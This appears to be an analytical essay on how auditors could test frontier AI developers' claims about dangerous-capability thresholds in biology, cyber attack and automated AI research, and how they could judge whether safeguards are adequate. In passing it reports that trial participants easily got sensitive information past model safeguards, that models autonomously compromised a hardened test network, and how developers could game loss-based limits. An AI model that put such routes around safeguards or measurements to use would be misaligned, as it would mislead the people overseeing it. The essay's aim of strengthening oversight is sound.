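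*Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) gives 33 guidelines for such trials, based on practice in medicine, psychology, economics and software engineering. They are grouped under five principles, which concern whether the trial measures the right thing, whether the AI caused the difference, whether the result applies elsewhere, whether the statistics support the conclusion, and whether others can check the work. Some of the advice is specific to AI, such as watching for people in the control group secretly using a chatbot and keeping the model's version fixed throughout the trial. The paper also documents how loosely organisations use the word "uplift". RAND applies it to any improvement in human performance that comes from AI, while OpenAI has used it for differences between versions of a model.

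The guidelines set a significance level of 0.005 for new claims that AI caused an effect, ten times stricter than Amazon's 5% before its correction. This protects readers of scientific work from false discoveries, but it would work badly as a trigger for safeguards. Restricting a model would take even stronger evidence, and almost any model would pass a small trial. The guidelines also call for effect sizes with confidence intervals, which are far more useful to an auditor because the auditor can compare an interval with any threshold.

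### A draft criterion

The following criterion would apply to a developer that claims its model is below the threshold for helping novices make known biological weapons. Its figures are placeholders.

- Criterion: compared with a control group using books and web search without generative AI, access to the model without its safeguards raises the share of novices who complete a harmless laboratory task by less than ten percentage points and makes success less than three times as likely. A novice has a science degree but no laboratory training in biology. Every participant has the same budget and eight weeks.
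- Evidence: a trial plan that the developer gave the auditor before recruiting anyone, the participants' qualifications, the results for everyone who started (including those who dropped out), the exact model version, and checks for secret AI use in the control group. The developer also reports results for a third group, which uses the best free AI models of the day.
- Test: the auditor recalculates both measures with 95% confidence intervals. The claim holds only if both intervals lie entirely below the limits. If they do not, or if nobody in the control group succeeds and the ratio cannot be calculated, the developer treats the model as having reached the threshold.
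- Remaining judgement: whether the harmless task is as hard as the dangerous one, whether volunteers try as hard as attackers would, and whether ten points and three times are the right limits.

Both models in the earlier example would fail, the first because it triples the success rate and the second because it adds 30 points. A developer that did not want to pay for such a trial could accept that its model has reached the threshold and put the safeguards in place. The auditor could then go straight to examining the safeguards.

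## What the uplift trials found and whether they could settle a threshold

Since 2023, researchers have tested whether AI helps people with biological tasks. Gupta and colleagues list eleven such studies, including their own, and a twelfth appeared in November 2026. Chan, Karatzikos and Georgakopoulos-Soares (2026) warn in *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* against comparing the uplift figures directly because the study designs differ so much. An auditor needs to know only whether a trial could settle a claim about a threshold, which doesn't require averaging the figures.

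If "significant uplift" means at least doubling a novice's chance of success, a trial shows it when the whole 95% interval for the risk ratio is above 2, and rules it out when the whole interval is below 2.

The early trials could not settle whether a model had crossed a threshold. OpenAI tested 100 people in 2024 and found that GPT-4 gave at most a mild advantage over the internet alone, too small to be statistically significant. RAND asked 15 teams to plan a biological attack and found no significant difference between teams with and without a language model. With so few teams, RAND could easily have missed a large effect, and the models it tested dated from the summer of 2023.

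### Eight weeks in a laboratory

A written plan does not show whether its author could carry it out, so in the summer of 2025 the research organisation Active Site put novices in a real laboratory. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial. The 153 participants, mostly undergraduates, had at most two weeks of hands-on experience with the main techniques. They had 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks to work alone on harmless versions of the steps for building a virus from its genetic sequence. Nobody taught them the techniques or told them which materials to use.

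An independent statistician randomly assigned 77 participants to a group that could use the latest models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI without safety filters. The other 76 could use the internet, but Active Site blocked their access to AI tools.

The main outcome, fixed in advance, was finishing three core tasks: growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. Four of the 77 people with models finished all three (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without (6.6%). The risk ratio was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the models might have cut the success rate by about three quarters or multiplied it by about 2.6.

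The partial results favoured the models. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of participants succeeded with models and 55.3% without, and the group with models succeeded about six days sooner. It also did better at 21 of the 22 steps tracked. In an unplanned analysis, Hong and colleagues pooled the trial's five tasks and estimated that models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with an interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Active Site's *Does frontier AI enhance novices in molecular biology?* interprets the main result as giving "some confidence there was not a large effect". That is fair if "large" means fivefold, but the interval does not rule out a doubling.

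This trial has many features an auditor would want. The researchers publicly registered their plan, and the staff who judged the samples did not know which group had produced them. The team did lower the pass mark for producing the virus after the trial ended, but before it learned who was in which group, and dated records would let an auditor confirm this order. The Frontier Model Forum, the industry body, helped fund the trial and had a representative on its advisory board, though funders had no authority over the design.

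### Eight sets of tasks on a computer

Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) got a very different result in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, using models of about the same age, including OpenAI's o3, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4. The researchers, mostly from SecureBio and the data and evaluation company Scale AI, gave 57 novices tasks from eight sets, ranging from multiple-choice questions to long design problems that required code. Participants had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Novices with models were 4.16 times as accurate as novices with only the internet, with an interval from 2.63 to 6.87.

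Four of the task sets came with scores from experts working without AI, and novices using models beat the experts on three of them. Models working alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting the models' best performance. Almost 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information despite the models' safeguards.

Ten of the 57 participants, who had no science background, answered all the written and multiple-choice questions, switching between the two conditions in a fixed pattern, not at random. The other 47 could program and typically did one long task each. A few participants also found questions and answers from two of the public sets online. These problems probably don't explain a fourfold difference, but the interval describes the ten people's answers better than those of novices in general.

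The blog post *Novice Uplift?* points out that the scores behind the ratio are low. Novices got about 5% right without AI models and 17% with them. The raw ratio of these scores is about 3.4, lower than the figure of 4.16, presumably because that figure comes from a statistical model.

### Trials with twenty people or fewer

*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial of ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, who had never worked in a biology laboratory. They had three days to insert a gene into bacteria and make the bacteria produce a protein. Five had ChatGPT o1 and the internet, and five had only the internet. Three of the five with ChatGPT finished at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If ChatGPT made no difference, a gap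 at least that large in its favour would arise by chance about a quarter of the time.

In Anthropic's small 2025 trial of bioweapon plans, the ratio was 2.53 for Opus 4 and 1.70 for the smaller Sonnet 4. The company also ran a laboratory study with eight people and found no evidence of uplift.

The newest trial appears in the *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), from Reflection, a company that publishes its models' weights. Twenty people without a scientific education had five hours to plan how to reconstruct a dangerous virus. Ten used Reflection's model, Beam, and ten used Kimi K3, a more capable model whose weights are also public. The average score was 0.4 with Beam and 6.6 with Kimi K3, but 17 of the 20 people scored zero. One person with Kimi K3 scored 56, about 85% of that group's total.

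Reflection acknowledges that its sample was small and the difference not statistically significant, yet it concludes that neither model offers novices material uplift. The trial cannot support that conclusion, because it had no group without a model and so could not measure uplift over the internet. Also, if one of ten novices does well with Kimi K3, the 95% interval for the share of all such novices who would do well runs from about 0.3% to 45%. Reflection points to the median of zero, but the danger comes from the unusual person who succeeds, and the median can be zero even when some people do.

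### Applying the doubling rule

| Trial | Outcome | Without and with a model | Ratio and 95% interval | Does the model at least double success? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Active Site, 153 people | Finishing three laboratory tasks | 6.6%, 5.2% | 0.79 (0.24 to 2.62) | Inconclusive |
| Active Site, pooled estimate | Success on a typical laboratory task | Not applicable | 1.42 (0.74 to 2.62) | Inconclusive |
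| Scale AI and SecureBio, 57 people | Correct answers on a computer | About 5%, 17% | 4.16 (2.63 to 6.87) | Yes |
| Los Alamos, 10 people | Finishing at the first attempt | 1 of 5, 3 of 5 | 3.0 (about 0.5 to 20) | Inconclusive |
| Anthropic, Opus 4 | Score of a written plan | 25%, 63% | 2.53 (at widest, about 1.4 to 4.4) | Inconclusive |

The Los Alamos interval is a rough calculation from the published counts, and the Anthropic interval depends on what the company meant by "plus or minus 13 points".

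Only the computer-based study settles whether a threshold was crossed. The laboratory trial's results could allow a developer to release its model or require it to add safeguards, depending on who bears the burden of proof.

The verdicts also depend on where the threshold is set. If the rule said "at least triples", the laboratory trial would rule this out, because its interval ends at 2.62, and the computer-based study would become inconclusive, because its interval starts at 2.63. The mid-2025 models would even pass a criterion that required the increase in success to be less than a tripling and less than ten percentage points, since the laboratory trial's interval for the difference runs from ten points lower to seven points higher. An auditor could endorse that claim even though the trial was too small to show whether the models had doubled success.

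### Why the outcome decides the answer

In the Los Alamos pilot, the measured uplift depended on which outcome the researchers counted. The ratio of people who finished with ChatGPT to those who finished without it was 3 at the first attempt. When people could try twice, four of five finished with ChatGPT and three of five without, a ratio of 1.3. Romero-Severson and colleagues also tested for the protein itself and found it in three samples from the ChatGPT group and two from the other, a ratio of 1.5. A company that had not chosen its outcome beforehand could report whichever ratio suited it.

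The success rate can't double on a task that more than half of novices complete without a model. In Active Site's cell-growing task, 55.3% succeeded without models, so even a perfect model could have raised the success rate by a factor of only 1.8. A developer that wanted a reassuring result under the doubling rule could choose such a task.

Long chains of tasks have the opposite effect. Suppose a novice has a 40% chance of completing each of three steps, and a model raises this to 50%. Success on each step becomes only 1.25 times as likely. But if the steps are independent, the chance of completing all three rises from 6.4% to 12.5%. A developer could truthfully report a modest effect on every step even though its model had nearly doubled the chance of completing the whole process.

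The outcome a trial measures also determines which skills matter. A model can supply most of what a person needs to answer a question about a failed experiment, but it cannot do the physical work of running one. Participants in both of Active Site's groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model, perhaps because videos show how to carry out the physical steps. One of the trial's organisers, writing for METR (2026), recalled that o3 had outperformed 94% of virology experts on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties, but that it was still unclear whether a novice could use such a model to do laboratory work they otherwise couldn't.

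An increase in laboratory success may not raise the risk of harm by as much. Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift* describes a survey in which forecasters associated a hypothetical fivefold uplift in a repeat of the trial with only a doubling in the likelihood of a human-caused outbreak. If they are right, a rule that triggers safeguards when laboratory success doubles would respond to a much smaller increase in outbreak risk. That may be sensible caution, but whoever sets the threshold should know how much smaller the increase in risk could be.

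A definition of significant uplift should therefore specify the outcome being measured as well as the ratio. For a threshold about making a weapon, the closest outcome that can be tested safely is finishing the whole sequence of harmless tasks. That outcome is also the hardest to measure precisely, because so few novices finish.

### How many people a trial would need

The usual way to choose the size of a trial is to decide what effect would matter and how often the trial should detect it. Researchers often aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance of a statistically significant result if the effect is real. If p₀ is the success rate without the model and p₁ the rate with it, the approximate number of people needed in each group is:

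n = (1.645 + 0.842)² × [p₀(1 − p₀) + p₁(1 − p₁)] / (p₁ − p₀)²

The figure 1.645 corresponds to a one-sided 5% significance test, the kind Active Site used, and 0.842 to 80% power. A doubling of Active Site's observed baseline would be a rise from 6.6% to 13.2%:

n = 6.18 × (0.0616 + 0.1146) / 0.066² ≈ 250

Active Site's larger group had 77 people, less than a third of the number needed. That number rises to about 280 under the stricter exact test that Active Site used for its main result.

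The tasks turned out to be much harder than anyone expected. The researchers had expected 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the group with models to finish, and 75 people in each group are enough to detect a gap that wide with 90% power. Outside experts and experienced forecasters also guessed too high, predicting 12% and 27%. Hong and colleagues calculated afterwards that the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting an odds ratio of 2, which at this baseline is slightly less than a doubling of the completion rate.

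Ruling out uplift also takes a larger trial than detecting it. The 250 figure is for showing that a model which doubles success has some effect. To show that a model with no effect does not double success, a trial at this baseline would need nearly 400 people in each group. A developer that bears the burden of proof would therefore need almost 800 volunteers, or about 125,000 hours of laboratory time at Active Site's 156 hours per person, to support one claim about one generation of models.

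An easier task would need fewer participants. If 30% of the control group succeeded, about 31 people in each group would be enough to detect a rise to 60%. But the easier the task, the less it resembles what an attacker has to do. Romero-Severson and colleagues instead recommend a task that almost nobody can finish without AI. This works well when a model raises people's chance of success from almost none to a good one, but poorly for detecting a doubling of a very small chance. Researchers could use a pilot with a few dozen people to find a task of intermediate difficulty, and Hong and colleagues suggest larger pilots for this reason.

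### Results for models that nobody uses now

By the time Active Site published its results in February 2026, six months after the last session, Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4.6. Anthropic has since moved on to the Mythos 5 series, which it treats as able to help people with basic technical training make known biological or chemical weapons. Models with public weights have improved too. The *Beam Model Technical Report* gives scores for 13 of them on the Human Pathogen Capabilities Test, one of the eight sets that Zhang and colleagues used. All 13 scored between 48% and 61%, compared with 31% for human experts. On *ABC-Bench* (2026), another of those sets, leading models match or beat experts at multi-step tasks such as designing DNA fragments.

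Better scores on questions do not prove better help in a laboratory, but there is now some evidence on why the mid-2025 models helped so little. Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026), in *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, examined the participants' laboratory notebooks and their conversations with the models. They studied the DNA assembly task, in which participants had to choose the right pieces from a list before doing any work by hand. That choice can be made on a computer, so a good model should have been able to help.

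Much of the failure that first looked like a lack of manual skill came from bad advice. In the original data, 56 of the 77 people with models had requested the right pieces, but only 12 of those 56 (21%) succeeded. Many of the 56 had requested several pieces and, according to their notebooks, then used the wrong ones. Only 29 people had used both the right pieces and the right method, and 12 of them (41%) succeeded. The researchers found that 2026 models no longer make several of the mistakes the earlier models made and cope better with badly worded questions.

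The reanalysis weakens any argument that novices' lack of manual skill will keep uplift small whatever the models can do, but it does not show that a new trial would find a doubling. People who chose the right pieces may also have been more careful, in which case 41% overstates how the others would have done with the right pieces. A developer that cited Active Site's trial in a safety case today would be citing evidence about models it has replaced. An auditor should accept the trial as evidence about a newer model only if the developer shows that the new model gives no better help at the points where the old ones failed.

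### Whether to test for significance at all

Romero-Severson and colleagues think it is a mistake to look for a statistically significant answer. They argue that people differ too much in aptitude, temperament and motivation, and that the outcome is too hard to measure, for a formal test to make sense. They would have researchers record in detail what happens at each stage, including how many mistakes people make, what kind they are, and how the AI changes people's reaction to errors. They also argue that uplift studies do not currently feed into a "go/no-go" decision that needs one unambiguous answer.

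Their own pilot supports part of this. In an early version of the trial, a ChatGPT that could see and speak repeatedly told volunteers to press a red button on equipment that had none. The researchers noticed this by watching volunteers while they were still designing the trial. It suggested a possible safeguard that a risk ratio would not have, which is that models could refuse to give detailed instructions for operating common laboratory equipment.

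They also offer a rule of thumb for the size of a trial. An attacker who has a 1% chance of giving up after each failure will make about a hundred attempts, so a success rate as low as 1% matters, and the group with AI should have at least a hundred people. But a group of a hundred has a 37% chance of producing no successes when the true rate is 1%. Reducing that chance to 5% would take about 300 people, more than the 250 needed to detect a doubling.

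Gupta and colleagues take the opposite view in Amazon's study of 527 people. They criticise earlier trials for not defining uplift beforehand, and argue that researchers should set measurable criteria before collecting data so that nobody can adjust the explanation to fit the result. Random assignment also partly answers the point about differences between people, because those differences then widen the interval but do not favour either group.

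The weakest part of the Los Alamos argument is its claim that nobody needs a yes or no. Amazon added safeguards because of its radiological result, and OpenAI has to decide before a release whether the model has reached "High". A company must still make these go/no-go decisions even if all it has is a detailed description of its volunteers' mistakes.

The Los Alamos researchers are right, however, that a yes or no from a significance test alone is a poor guide. A non-significant result can mean that the model has no effect or that the trial was too small to detect one, and an interval distinguishes the two. A trial can provide more than a yes or no, as Hong and colleagues did by reporting intervals and tracking 22 separate steps. Rodriguez and colleagues later used the trial's records to find where the models' advice had gone wrong.

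Romero-Severson and colleagues accept that nobody can run a laboratory trial for every model release. They propose running one or a few large trials, perhaps through a consortium, and turning the points where AI made a difference into tests that researchers can run quickly on each new model. Choosing the right pieces of DNA would make a good test, because a model can answer in minutes and the answer is easy to check. But a better model may remove the old obstacles and leave people stuck at a step no test covers, so someone would have to repeat the large trial every so often.

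### When the evidence comes from a few experts

Testing the threshold on known weapons in a trial with hundreds of people is expensive. A trial that size is close to impossible for the threshold on novel weapons, because that threshold concerns well-funded teams of specialists. Researchers would have to assign whole teams at random, and few people are qualified to judge the work.

Anthropic therefore relied mainly on expert judgement when it concluded that Mythos 5.1 could not replace the rare expertise needed for such a weapon. Outside critics who examined the public evidence in September 2026 agreed that the model probably fell short of the threshold, but objected that the conclusion depended too heavily on subjective assessments by a few people, possibly fewer than ten. Only three experts gave feedback on chemical weapons.

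Three expert opinions can rule out very little. If 63% of all qualified experts would find the model seriously helpful, and Anthropic chose three of them at random, there would still be a 5% chance that all three would say it was not. Companies also do not choose experts at random, and an expert who already works with a developer may see the model differently from one who doesn't.

The critics also doubted one of the automated tests, in which the model had to design sequences of RNA, a molecule related to DNA. Human participants had two to three hours, while the model had up to two hours of tool use and a million tokens, the units of text that models read and write. The critics estimated that the humans had two to ten times the model's resources. Models often do better on hard problems when they can use more tokens, so the test may have understated what Mythos 5.1 can do. Anthropic could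 address this by publishing how the score changes as the token limit increases.

An auditor judging such a claim cannot apply the doubling rule, but can ask for more than the company's summary. The developer could disclose how many experts it consulted, how it chose them, and what verdict each one gave before hearing the others. If one expert in eight thought the model could replace a specialist, the auditor should see that expert's reasons, which an average score would hide.

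## Thresholds measured on the model: cyber attack and AI research

A model can do cyber attack and AI research work itself, so testers can set it a task and see whether it succeeds. This is cheaper than testing biological thresholds, where researchers have to measure how much a model helps people. An attack on the hardest simulated network that Britain's AI Security Institute has built typically costs a few hundred dollars in model usage.

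Such tests take little effort to repeat, so two auditors can more easily get the same result. They may still disagree about whether that result meets the developer's definition.

### OpenAI's "Critical" level for cyber attack

OpenAI rates a model "Critical" in cybersecurity if it can find unknown flaws of every severity in "many hardened real-world critical systems" and build working attacks on them without human help. A model also qualifies if it can plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets, from start to finish, given only a general goal. In August 2026, OpenAI said it could not rule out that its forthcoming model Astra had reached this level. By September it had decided that Astra had, making it the first model OpenAI rated Critical, the security news site OODA Loop reported.

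This definition avoids two of the hardest parts of defining uplift, since it needs no baseline and no description of the person using the model. But OpenAI doesn't explain "many" or "hardened", which matters when an auditor applies the definition to test results. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*, by Irregular, a security company that tested the model with OpenAI, reports that GPT-6 Astra solved 86 of 226 challenges based on real systems, compared with 34 for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol, but had no successful attacks on "fully hardened targets". An auditor with only this evidence could reasonably doubt the "Critical" rating.

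### The Zero Energy test

In December, the AI Security Institute published Zero Energy, a test that comes closer to a whole attack. It is a simulated company network that the institute spent five months designing, building and securing, with help from the security firm SpecterOps. Britain's National Cyber Security Centre reviewed the design. Unlike the institute's earlier networks, Zero Energy has no weak path planted for a model to find.

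According to the AI Security Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), both models compromised the network in every completed run, while GPT-5.6 Sol never did. Constantin (2026) reports in *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* that GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs, with a median time of 15.4 hours and a median cost of $168. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, taking 42.6 hours and $429.

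The conditions were easier than those of a real attack. The institute had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, nobody was defending the network, and a setup error gave the models more initial access than intended. Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) points out that the result therefore does not show that a user of the public version could break into a real company.

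Switching off the safeguards was right for testing a capability threshold, which concerns what a model can do without restrictions. The missing defenders and extra access are more of a problem, because neither appears in OpenAI's definition.

| Words in the definition | What the institute tested | Does the result support them? |
|---|---|---|
| Without human help | The models worked unaided | Yes |
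| New strategies | The network had no planted route, and the models formed hypotheses and built their own tools | Largely |
| From start to finish | The models compromised the network but began with extra access | In part |
| Hardened targets | The network had strong security controls but no active defenders | Only if "hardened" does not require a security team |
| Many real-world critical systems | One simulated company network | No |

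The word "many" applies only to finding flaws, so a model can still reach the threshold by carrying out whole attacks. The institute concluded that its results support OpenAI's rating of both models. That conclusion is reasonable when a company has already called its own model dangerous. But a company that wanted to deny the danger could point to the missing defenders and the extra access, and the definition would not resolve the dispute.

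Twelve successes in twelve runs imply, with 95% confidence, a success rate of at least 74% on this network. This result gives little information about other networks, because all twelve runs attacked the same one. An auditor should also ask what happened in the GPT-6 Astra runs that did not finish, since the count of 11 out of 11 excludes them.

OpenAI could make the threshold much easier to audit by stating how many networks a model must compromise, in what share of runs, with what starting access, and whether anyone is defending the networks. It would also have to replace the tests regularly. *GPT-6 Astra*, an article from the consultancy noze, reports that Astra scored 100% on the hacking benchmark ExploitBench but only 39.0% on a version that uses flaws from the previous three months.

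Zero Energy became too easy even sooner. Henry de Zoete, the institute's chief executive, wrote that the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer". GPT-6.2 Astra always succeeds, so the success rate can't show whether a later model is better, but time and cost still can. A threshold set on the median cost of a successful attack would stay informative for longer than one set on success alone.

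### Replacing the researchers or doubling the pace

Anthropic's threshold for automated research covers any field in which rapid progress could threaten international security, such as energy, robotics or weapons. For now, Anthropic assesses only AI research, which suits current models and is easier to measure. The threshold can be met in either of two ways:

- Replacement: Anthropic's models could do the work of all its research scientists and research engineers, at no more than about five times the cost.
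- Acceleration: AI capabilities improve at twice the baseline rate. It must also be plausible that automated research is a substantial cause, so that the trend seems likely to lead to still faster progress.

Neither condition resembles the Zero Energy test. Nobody can observe replacement directly unless Anthropic stops using its researchers. The replacement condition also requires models to replace the "entire set", so a company whose models did 95% of the research could still say it had not met the condition. Acceleration is easier to observe, but an auditor has to measure it over the company's history rather than by testing one model.

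Anthropic explains in a footnote that "double the rate" means as much progress in one year as the baseline would bring in two. If computing power and the efficiency of algorithms each grow threefold in a normal year, the combined gain is ninefold in one year and 81-fold in two. A company would therefore need a gain of roughly 81-fold in one year to reach the doubled rate.

The new rate must be double both the rate Anthropic would expect and the fastest "extended" rate it has seen without significant help from AI. Another footnote defines "extended" as at least three model generations, but this applies to the baseline, and Anthropic does not say how long the faster progress must last. Acceleration that Anthropic expects but has not yet observed can also meet the threshold.

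### How version 3.1 settled a double reading

In version 3.0, the February 2026 rewrite, Anthropic described the threshold as compressing two years of 2018–2024 progress into one year. Readers pointed out that this could mean either that AI capabilities improve twice as fast or that researchers become twice as productive. In version 3.1, five weeks after version 3.0, Anthropic specified that it meant a doubling in the pace of capability improvement.

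The two readings can produce opposite verdicts. Suppose AI doubles researchers' productivity and algorithms improve ninefold in a year instead of threefold, while computing power still grows threefold. The combined gain is 27-fold, or one and a half years of normal progress, well short of the 81-fold gain of two normal years. An auditor who measured productivity would say that the company had crossed the threshold, while one who measured capabilities would say that it had not. Anthropic did not regard the clarification as a significant change to its policy, but in March either auditor could have defended their verdict from the text.

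### Does a sevenfold speed-up count?

The clarified wording still leaves a lot open, as figures that OpenAI published in November make clear. They concern pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict a vast amount of text. Suppose a test text has N tokens, and the model gives probability pᵢ to the token that actually comes i-th. Then:

loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln pᵢ

perplexity = e^loss

A perplexity of 4 means the model is as uncertain as if it were choosing between four equally likely tokens. Lower perplexity is better.

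*Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for METR, uses OpenAI's figures for 13 models tested on a fixed sample of the company's own code. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 to early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after February 2026, 7.1 times as fast.

Anthropic's threshold refers to "aggregate" capabilities, and predicting one company's code is only part of those. A sevenfold speed-up measured that way would seem to cross the threshold easily if OpenAI used it. But a broader measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), shows no matching break in its trend, so an auditor who used it would not find a sevenfold speed-up. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), an article on a Swedish technology site, describes METR's tentative explanation for the gap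 between the two measures, that models differ in how well they use longer outputs.

The choice of baseline matters almost as much. The pseudonymous commenter gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, argues that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then released a model in about March that combined two years of research. If so, the baseline was unusually slow and the jump includes delayed gains. By a rough calculation, at 0.156 a year, loss fell by about 0.117 in the nine months after February. If those gains took two years longer to produce, the rate is 0.117 over 2.75 years, or about 0.043 a year, which is 1.9 times the old rate and just below a doubling.

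The same doubt affects OpenAI's own indicator, which is a generational improvement in a fifth of the time it took in 2024. If a generation means a fixed fall in loss, OpenAI now produces one in about a seventh of the 2024 time. But according to gw, OpenAI's pretraining had stalled during a period that includes 2024.

### Whose progress, and what caused it

Anthropic's own figures are much closer to the threshold. *Updates from METR report* (Davidson, 2026), published by the research organisation Forethought, says that in November METR estimated that progress at the company had roughly doubled in speed, and guessed that AI was the main reason. Growth in training compute had not sped up, which makes compute a less likely explanation. But METR also thought that factors other than AI had probably contributed in late 2025, and the details are redacted.

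The blogger nostalgebraist (2024) offers another explanation in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, a long-running thread. OpenAI's rate of progress roughly doubled in 2024, when it introduced reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. Anthropic's rate doubled in late 2025, which might reflect the same change made later. Epoch AI, the research group behind the ECI, likewise found that reasoning models have improved about two to three times as fast as other models.

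Anthropic compares its progress with the fastest extended rate "we've observed", but that phrase is ambiguous. If it covers only Anthropic's own models, Anthropic's pace has roughly doubled. If it also covers OpenAI's models, the baseline is the faster rate that OpenAI reached in 2024, which Anthropic has only somewhat exceeded.

The choice of models can also change the verdict. In *dprkay's Shortform*, another commenter, dprkay (2026), redrew METR's graph of Anthropic's models in several ways. In one version, which treats the larger Mythos models as a one-off jump, the pace afterwards was only 1.63 times the earlier pace. Such variation is probably unavoidable with so few models on the graph, which is a reason to decide which models to include before anyone sees the results.

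Once progress has doubled, the question of cause is easier to settle, because Anthropic requires only that automated research be a plausible cause of a substantial part of the doubling. To rule this out, a rival explanation such as nostalgebraist's would have to fit the data and also make it implausible that AI played a large role.

### Perplexity as a shared limit

OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published the company's loss figures in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (2026), partly to propose perplexity as a measure that developers could share. On 30 November, OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, by chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman, called for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Developers would need safeguards in place before each step up, Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter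 than people AI can get*. Altman added that the limits could rise as human abilities and confidence in safety measures grow, according to Landymore (2026) in *Sam Altman Says He’s Deeply Concerned AI Is Progressing Too Fast*.

Perplexity is appealing for audits because an auditor could recalculate it from the model and the test text without consulting an expert panel. It also reflects improvements in algorithms, which a limit on computing power would not capture. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, calls it a good candidate for one measure of progress among others.

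Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026). He published his company's own loss curve and called loss an excellent research tool, but he saw serious drawbacks in using it as a limit. Loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, the later stage of training in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, notes that OpenAI's GPT-4o and o3 had roughly the same pretraining loss but capability scores of 127 and 149, so a limit on loss that allowed GPT-4o would also have allowed o3.

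Kaplan also considers loss easy to game, and warns that a limit would push developers towards more reinforcement learning. To make its model look bad at prediction when the test text is code, a developer could leave much of the code out of pretraining and teach the model to program later. The measured loss would stay high, but the finished model could still program very well.

Comparing companies by their models' loss on a fixed text could also mislead, since one developer might do better simply by having trained on more text like it. Patel and Han (2026), in *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data*, trained small models using methods and datasets from 2019 to 2025, and did not compare them this way because the models had learned from different data. An auditor could make gaming harder by using secret texts from many fields, but would still need to test the finished model.

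Pachocki's proposal partly allows for this. As Kaplan describes it, each company would base its limits on loss and other measurements, and would not cross a limit until it could understand and monitor its models well enough. The other measurements would have to cover what reinforcement learning adds, so most of the difficulty of defining "aggregate capabilities" would remain.

Landymore reports that Anthropic will also now wait 14 days before using a new frontier model to improve later ones. This rule doesn't depend on measuring progress. An auditor could check it by comparing two dates, provided that Anthropic defines what counts as using a model for that purpose.

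### A draft criterion

The following criterion would apply to a developer that claims AI has not doubled the pace of its progress. The figures and dates are placeholders.

- Criterion: over the past year, the developer's best models improved less than twice as fast as during its fastest earlier period. That period covers at least three model generations, each from a new pretraining run, and ends before 2025. The developer measures both rates on two indexes that score finished models, and agrees the indexes with the auditor in advance.
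- Evidence: the date and scores of every model, including those it uses only internally, with records of computing power, staff numbers and major changes in training methods.
- Test: the auditor calculates the ratio of the two rates on each index, with a 95% confidence interval, and repeats the calculation leaving out one model at a time. The claim holds if every interval lies entirely below 2. Otherwise the developer treats the threshold as reached, unless its records show that AI did little of the work behind the speed-up.
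- Remaining judgement: how much of the speed-up AI caused, and whether the indexes cover the abilities that matter most for research.

If METR's estimate is right, Anthropic would fail the numerical part of this test, because an interval around a speed-up of roughly two would almost certainly include two. Anthropic would then have to argue about what caused the speed-up. An auditor with access to its records could examine nostalgebraist's explanation far better than outsiders can, because the records would show when Anthropic began large-scale reasoning training and what its researchers were using AI for at the time.

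## Whether adequate safeguards can be tested

Once a model reaches a threshold, its developer has to show that the safeguards are good enough. Most frameworks express this standard in a word or two, and the wording determines how much an auditor can check.

### Absolute, relative and argued standards

Some frameworks set an absolute standard, which limits the risk that may remain. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) calls for safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm. In 2025, Google aimed to keep remaining risk at "acceptable levels", according to a comparison by the Future of Life Institute. The EU's Code of Practice calls for "appropriate" safety measures and "adequate" security. Until February 2026, Anthropic promised to keep risks "below acceptable levels".

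A relative standard compares the safeguards with something else. Anthropic now promises filters "at least as robust as" its first Constitutional Classifiers, which are AI systems that scan requests and answers for dangerous content. OpenAI allows itself to lower its safeguards if a competitor releases an equally dangerous model with weaker safeguards, but it must say so publicly, stay more protective than the competitor and judge that the change does not meaningfully increase overall risk.

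An argued standard requires a convincing case, such as the "strong argument" that Anthropic recommends to every frontier developer. OpenAI is moving in this direction for training. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* calls safety cases an "aspirational north star", and the company is working on a framework to codify the practice.

| Standard | Typical wording | What an auditor can do | Main weakness |
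|---|---|---|---|
| Absolute | "Sufficiently minimize", "acceptable" | Compare the remaining risk with a written limit | Without a limit, the auditor can only confirm that somebody made a decision |
| Relative | "At least as robust as" | Run the same attacks on both systems | Safeguards that suited an old model may be too weak for a more capable one |
| Argued | "A strong argument" | Check the facts and the reasoning | Two reviewers may disagree about what is strong |

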